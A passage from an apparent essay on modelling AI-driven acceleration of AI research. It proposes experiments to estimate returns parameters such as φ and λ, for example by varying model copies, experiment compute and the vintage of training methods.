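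The effect of φ on growth would show up later. If effective input stayed at its new level until A had doubled, growth would still be 4.9 times the original rate with a φ of 0.5, but only 0.8 times with a φ of −2.1. In practice developers will keep adding chips and better models, so the test works only if they also record how much those additions increase research input.

### Measurements that would separate the cases

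AI researchers are much easier to experiment on than people. A laboratory can run the same model a thousand times, vary one input and keep the rest fixed. Several measurements would help:

- To estimate λ, run different numbers of copies of one model on the same problem, with enough computing power for each copy's experiments. Tenfold more copies should speed up progress tenfold if λ is 1 and 3.2-fold if it is 0.5. Repeating the test with a mixture of different models would show how much of the duplication comes from copies thinking alike.
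- To find out how far experiments limit progress, change the computing power for experiments while keeping the number of AI researchers the same, and then do the reverse.
- To correct r for growing training runs, test each year's new methods at the previous year's scale, as Davidson proposes, and publish the result alongside spending on people and computing.
- To separate AI assistance from other causes of faster progress, give some teams less access to it and compare their results over several months.

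Estimating φ requires varying the technology while keeping the researcher the same. A laboratory could take the best training methods of 2019, 2022 and 2025 and have the same AI model try to improve each of them with the same budget. Since δ and L would be equal in every trial, the percentage gains should be proportional to A^(φ−1). The gain from improving a method ten times as efficient as another should be 3.2 times smaller if φ is 0.5 and about 1,300 times smaller if φ is −2.1.

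Later papers describe how people improved the 2019 methods, so a model trained on those papers would make the early gains look too easy. The test so needs models trained only on text from before each date, but otherwise as similar as possible. Repeating it with a more capable model, and with human teams where affordable, would help check whether φ depends on who does the research. If the better researcher's gains are larger by the same factor at every level of technology, only δ differs. If that factor grows as the methods improve, φ depends on the researcher.
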